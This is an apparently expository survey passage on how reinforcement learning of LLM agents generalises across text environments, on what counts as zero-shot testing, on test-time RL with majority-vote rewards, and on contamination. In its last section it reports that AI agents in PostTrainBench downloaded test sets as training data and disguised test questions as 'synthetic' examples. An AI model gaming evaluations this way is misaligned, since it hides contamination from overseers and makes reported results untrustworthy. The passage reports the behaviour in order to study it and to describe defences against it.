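The base model also needs a fair test, because the prompt format can lower its score. Wu and colleagues found that Qwen's base models did much worse on MATH-500 when the questions were in the official chat format. Much of the apparent benefit of reinforcement learning came from the model adapting to this format and recovering the score it could already reach without it.

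### Large gains at home, small gains elsewhere

*Can RL Improve Generalization of LLM Agents?* (Xi, Guo and colleagues, 2026) measured these gains for two Qwen2.5 models, with 3 billion (3B) and 7 billion (7B) parameters. The paper's "base" models had already learned to follow instructions but had not gone through this reinforcement learning stage.

The experiment used five text environments. In WebShop the agent looks for a product that fits a description, and in SearchQA it answers questions using a search engine. In TextCraft it crafts Minecraft items, in ALFWorld it does household tasks, and in BabyAI it moves around a grid world. The training algorithm, GRPO, compares several attempts at the same task and reinforces those that score above the group's average. Each test score is an average over eight attempts per task.

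The first experiments kept the environment fixed and changed the tasks, and what the agents learned carried over well to new and harder ones. The 7B model trained only on easy WebShop tasks improved from 17.4 to 77.5 on hard tasks. Training on easy tasks and then on hard ones usually worked better than mixing them.

They then trained in one environment and tested in all five. The table shows the 7B model's scores, with a row for each test environment and a column for each training environment.

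| Tested on | Base model | After WebShop | After SearchQA | After TextCraft | After ALFWorld | After BabyAI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| WebShop | 28.59 | 86.50 | 47.07 | 38.30 | 34.31 | 10.25 |
| SearchQA | 31.19 | 33.28 | 46.12 | 32.19 | 29.59 | 29.41 |
| TextCraft | 33.63 | 40.75 | 35.25 | 80.88 | 36.13 | 39.25 |
| ALFWorld | 26.56 | 24.13 | 16.75 | 31.50 | 92.00 | 28.13 |
| BabyAI | 67.00 | 79.21 | 80.33 | 77.95 | 72.91 | 88.79 |

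The held-in gain below is the improvement in the training environment, and the held-out gain is the average improvement in the other four.

| Trained on | Held-in, 3B | Held-out, 3B | Held-in, 7B | Held-out, 7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WebShop | +72.56 | +6.29 | +57.91 | +4.75 |
| SearchQA | +18.13 | +4.69 | +14.93 | +5.91 |
| TextCraft | +59.38 | −0.66 | +47.25 | +6.65 |
| ALFWorld | +78.62 | +4.91 | +65.44 | +3.13 |
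| BabyAI | +24.72 | +1.40 | +21.79 | −3.23 |

On average, the 3B model gained about 51 points in its training environment and 3.32 elsewhere. The 7B model gained about 41 and 3.44.

Even the small held-out gains are uneven. For the 7B model, more than 60% of the total held-out gain came from tests in BabyAI. Training in other environments raised scores in BabyAI by 10.6 points on average, but lowered them by 1.4 points in ALFWorld and produced no gain in SearchQA. BabyAI has only 90 test tasks and TextCraft 100, so differences of a few points may be due to chance.

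According to Xi and colleagues, agents transfer poorly to ALFWorld and SearchQA because these environments have strict rules about valid actions and give sparse feedback. ALFWorld returns "Nothing happens" for every invalid command, which gives the agent no hint about what to try instead. BabyAI and TextCraft require less background knowledge, which may make skills easier to reuse there.

After training on SearchQA, the 7B model's score on WebShop rose from 28.59 to 47.07, the largest held-out gain. Both environments involve searching. The base model tended to paste the whole shopping instruction into the search bar, while the trained agent searched for the key details. Yet training on WebShop raised the SearchQA score by only 2 points, so similarity between two environments does not guarantee transfer in both directions.

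The worst result was also in WebShop, where the 7B model's score fell from 28.59 to 10.25 after training on BabyAI. BabyAI lists the available actions at every step, and Xi and colleagues think the agent came to depend on this list. That can't fully explain the drop, because the 3B model's score rose from 15.30 to 28.36 after the same training.

Training in a second environment usually did little harm to performance in the first. The 7B model that trained on WebShop and then TextCraft scored 86.32 on WebShop and 82.50 on TextCraft, about as well as separate agents trained on each. Because both environments belong to $C_{train}$, these scores show that the agent can learn several environments without forgetting, but not that it generalises to a new one. Training on all five environments together gave similar results to training on them in sequence.

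All of this comes from one family of models and one algorithm, with mostly default settings.

### Which training environments transfer best

A developer who doesn't know where an agent will be used still has to choose which environments to train it in. In *Paying Less Generalization Tax*, Liu, Guan and colleagues (2026) looked for properties of the training environment that predict how well an agent performs in other environments. They used Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and four environments: WebShop, ALFWorld, SciWorld (experiments in a simulated laboratory) and Sokoban (a puzzle where the player pushes a box to a target).

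The original model almost always failed in WebShop and SciWorld, so the study used two better starting points. The first was the model after 20 reinforcement learning updates on WebShop. The second was the model after training on a mix of expert demonstrations in SciWorld and its own attempts in ALFWorld and WebShop. From the second starting point, training in any one environment lowered the success rate in the other three.

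| Trained on | Gain in that environment | Average change in the others | Characters per observation | Steps per attempt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SciWorld | +20.2 | −2.2 | 2,851 | 43.5 |
| Sokoban | +35.7 | −3.7 | 3,114 | 44.0 |
| WebShop | +28.7 | −4.7 | 3,063 | 33.9 |
| ALFWorld | +60.6 | −6.7 | 1,572 | 42.0 |

The last two columns show the properties that Liu and colleagues think matter. With longer observations, the agent has to pick out the relevant information, and attempt length is meant to indicate how much planning a task needs. SciWorld and Sokoban are fairly high on both and did the least damage to other abilities. Realism seemed to matter little, since the abstract Sokoban puzzle did less damage than ALFWorld's household tasks.

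To check whether the ALFWorld agents forgot more only because they had learned more about their own environment, Liu and colleagues trained the Sokoban agents for twice as long. The gain in Sokoban rose to 68.4 points, more than the ALFWorld agents had gained in ALFWorld, but the average loss elsewhere was still only 4.7 points.

Four environments are too few to establish that two properties explain the ranking, and Liu and colleagues call this evidence indicative. The measure of planning is also doubtful because it counts every failed attempt as 50 steps, so it largely reflects how often the starting model fails. If 14.1% of Sokoban attempts succeed, as in the main test, failures contribute about 43 of the average 44 steps.

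The evidence for longer observations is stronger because they also tested it experimentally. They added irrelevant text, such as a remark about the colour of a wall, to the observations in half of the training episodes. The total success rate in the other environments rose in all six comparisons. In the clearest case from the second starting point, agents trained on WebShop improved from 17.0% to 25.8% in ALFWorld, from 9.0% to 11.8% in Sokoban and from 13.8% to 15.5% in SciWorld. From the first starting point, however, scores in Sokoban fell slightly. The source of the added text also matters. For example, they suggest inserting WebShop pages into ALFWorld, but WebShop would then no longer be entirely unfamiliar to an agent trained that way.

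Agents that wrote out their reasoning before acting also kept more of their other abilities. After training on ALFWorld from the second starting point, agents that reasoned succeeded in 30.5% of WebShop tasks, while agents that did not reason succeeded in 1.0%. Testing only in ALFWorld would not have shown this difference, because reasoning did not always help there.

The two studies seem to disagree about whether training in one environment helps or harms performance in others. After training on ALFWorld, the WebShop score rose from 28.59 to 34.31 for the 7B model of Xi and colleagues, but fell from 38.3 to 30.5 for the Llama model of Liu and colleagues. The studies used different models and baselines. The Llama model had already been trained on WebShop before either set of experiments began, so its fall mostly reflects forgetting. Sokoban was the only environment absent from the preparation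 of both starting points. Its scores rose slightly from the first starting point (12.5 to 14.0 after ALFWorld and 12.8 after WebShop) and fell from the second (14.1 to 9.8 and 9.0, respectively).

We also cannot yet rank training environments reliably. Training on TextCraft produced the lowest held-out gain for the 3B Qwen model and the highest for the 7B one. In both studies, a large improvement in the training environment was a poor predictor of performance in other environments.

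### Where zero-shot testing ends

A language model can use extra information or computation at test time in several ways, and the one-episode rule permits only some of them.

If a developer puts worked examples from the training environments in the prompt, the examples are a fixed part of the policy, much like its weights. A record of an earlier attempt at the test task would break the zero-shot rule, because it is data from the test instance. An example of a different task in a held-out environment is acceptable if each task is a separate context, but not if the whole environment is one context.

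As with other forms of memory, whether notes make a test adaptive depends on how long the agent keeps them. In a zero-shot test, the agent may write notes and read them later in the same attempt. If it keeps them for its next attempt at the task, the test becomes adaptive, and the report should state the number of attempts $K$. In ARC-AGI-3, notes carry over from level to level, so whether the test is adaptive depends on what counts as an episode.

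Repeated sampling means generating several answers to the same problem. For a written question, the model can draft 64 answers privately and submit the most common one. This is still a single episode, since nothing outside the model responds to the drafts. In WebShop, 64 attempts would be 64 episodes, and reporting the best of them is a different test from reporting their average. If each attempt succeeds independently with probability 0.2, the chance that at least one of 16 succeeds is

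$$1 - 0.8^{16} \approx 0.97.$$

An agent that fails four times out of five would look almost perfect.

The last method is to update the model's weights on the test questions without using the correct answers. In *TTRL* (test-time reinforcement learning), Zuo, Zhang and colleagues (2025) sampled 64 answers to each question, treated the most common one as correct, and rewarded the answers that matched it. Qwen2.5-Math-7B improved from 12.9% to 40.2% on AIME 2024, a set of 30 competition problems, but fell slightly from 29.1% to 27.7% on GPQA, a set of difficult science questions.

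This breaks the one-episode rule, because the model trains on the test questions before its scored attempt. If each of the 80 rounds of training on AIME 2024 covers every question, the model produces $30 \times 64 \times 80 = 153{,}600$ answers before that attempt. Zuo and colleagues compare the method with training on the test questions *and* their correct answers, and the two did almost equally well on MATH-500. They also report large improvements when the model trains on one problem set and is tested on another, so that it has not practised on the test questions.

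A model might instead receive one question, update its weights using only its own drafts, answer, and then have its weights reset. The rule would permit this unless the test also required fixed weights.

| Method | Permitted by the one-episode rule? |
|---|---|
| Examples from training environments in the prompt | yes |
| A record of an earlier attempt at the test task | no |
| Notes used within one attempt | yes |
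| Notes kept for the next attempt at the same task | no |
| Private drafts before one submitted answer | yes |
| Several attempts in the environment, keeping the best | no |
| Training on the test questions before the scored attempt | no |

### Learning without the right answers

A model can improve by rewarding its own most common answer because many of the rewards can be correct even when that answer is wrong. Suppose the right answer is 5 and ten attempts give 3, 3, 3, 1, 2, 4, 6, 7, 8 and 9. The vote wrongly picks 3, but the seven attempts that gave other answers are also wrong and correctly receive no reward. Zuo and colleagues found this pattern on AIME 2024, where at first the vote was right for only 37% of questions but 92% of the individual rewards were correct.

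More votes don't help if the model's most common answer is wrong. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) show this for questions with two possible answers in *On the Reliability of Majority-Vote Pseudo-Labels in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning*. If the model is right 40% of the time, a vote among three attempts is right 35% of the time and a vote among nine is right 27% of the time. Without outside information, the model has no way to distinguish a confident mistake from a confident correct answer. *Tool Verification for Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes how such a mistake gains votes from round to round, and uses external tools to check the answers.

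He, Zuo and colleagues (2026) argue in *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?* that this kind of training mainly strengthens the model's existing preferences. They trained a small Qwen model on 25 problems, one at a time, with a related method that rewards confidence. In 22 cases, the model only became more confident in its original answer, right or wrong. With majority voting, training stayed stable on sets of up to 128 problems but broke down on sets of 512 or more, as the model's answers became more consistent but less accurate.

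Another test used 32 training problems on which the vote was almost always wrong, and the model still improved on two other problem sets. A model can therefore score higher after test-time training without having worked out the answers to its training questions. Memorisation may also contribute to the gains of Qwen2.5-Math-7B, which could partly recite AIME 2024, AMC and MATH-500. However, it is unlikely to explain all the gains from TTRL, since Llama3.1-8B also improved, from 4.6% to 10.0% on AIME 2024.

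### Keeping held-out environments held out

Contamination can also happen after pretraining. *PostTrainBench* (2026) studies AI agents that further train other language models. An automated audit raised 23 contamination flags across five agents. Most often, an agent had downloaded the test set and used it as training data. Some agents also put test questions in their scripts, disguised as "synthetic" examples. The reinforcement learning stage may therefore include test contexts that the experimenter did not choose to include.

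One defence against contamination is to look for traces of it in the trained model. *LaRA* (2026) does this for contamination during reinforcement learning by examining the model's internal representations, but its experiments cover only public mathematics data. Another defence is to mark test files with a distinctive string, which works only if developers use it to filter the files out of their training data. *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026) warns that any fixed test set may enter the training data over time, and describes tests that generate new problems for each evaluation.

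Most of this evidence concerns written questions. Interactive environments can leak in more ways, because a model's training data may include the rules or source code even if it includes none of the test tasks. New levels from the same generator would prevent the model from reciting a stored solution, but it could still use what it learned about the rules from its training data. To test whether an agent can discover unfamiliar rules, an experimenter needs an environment with new rules and must keep them private until the test.
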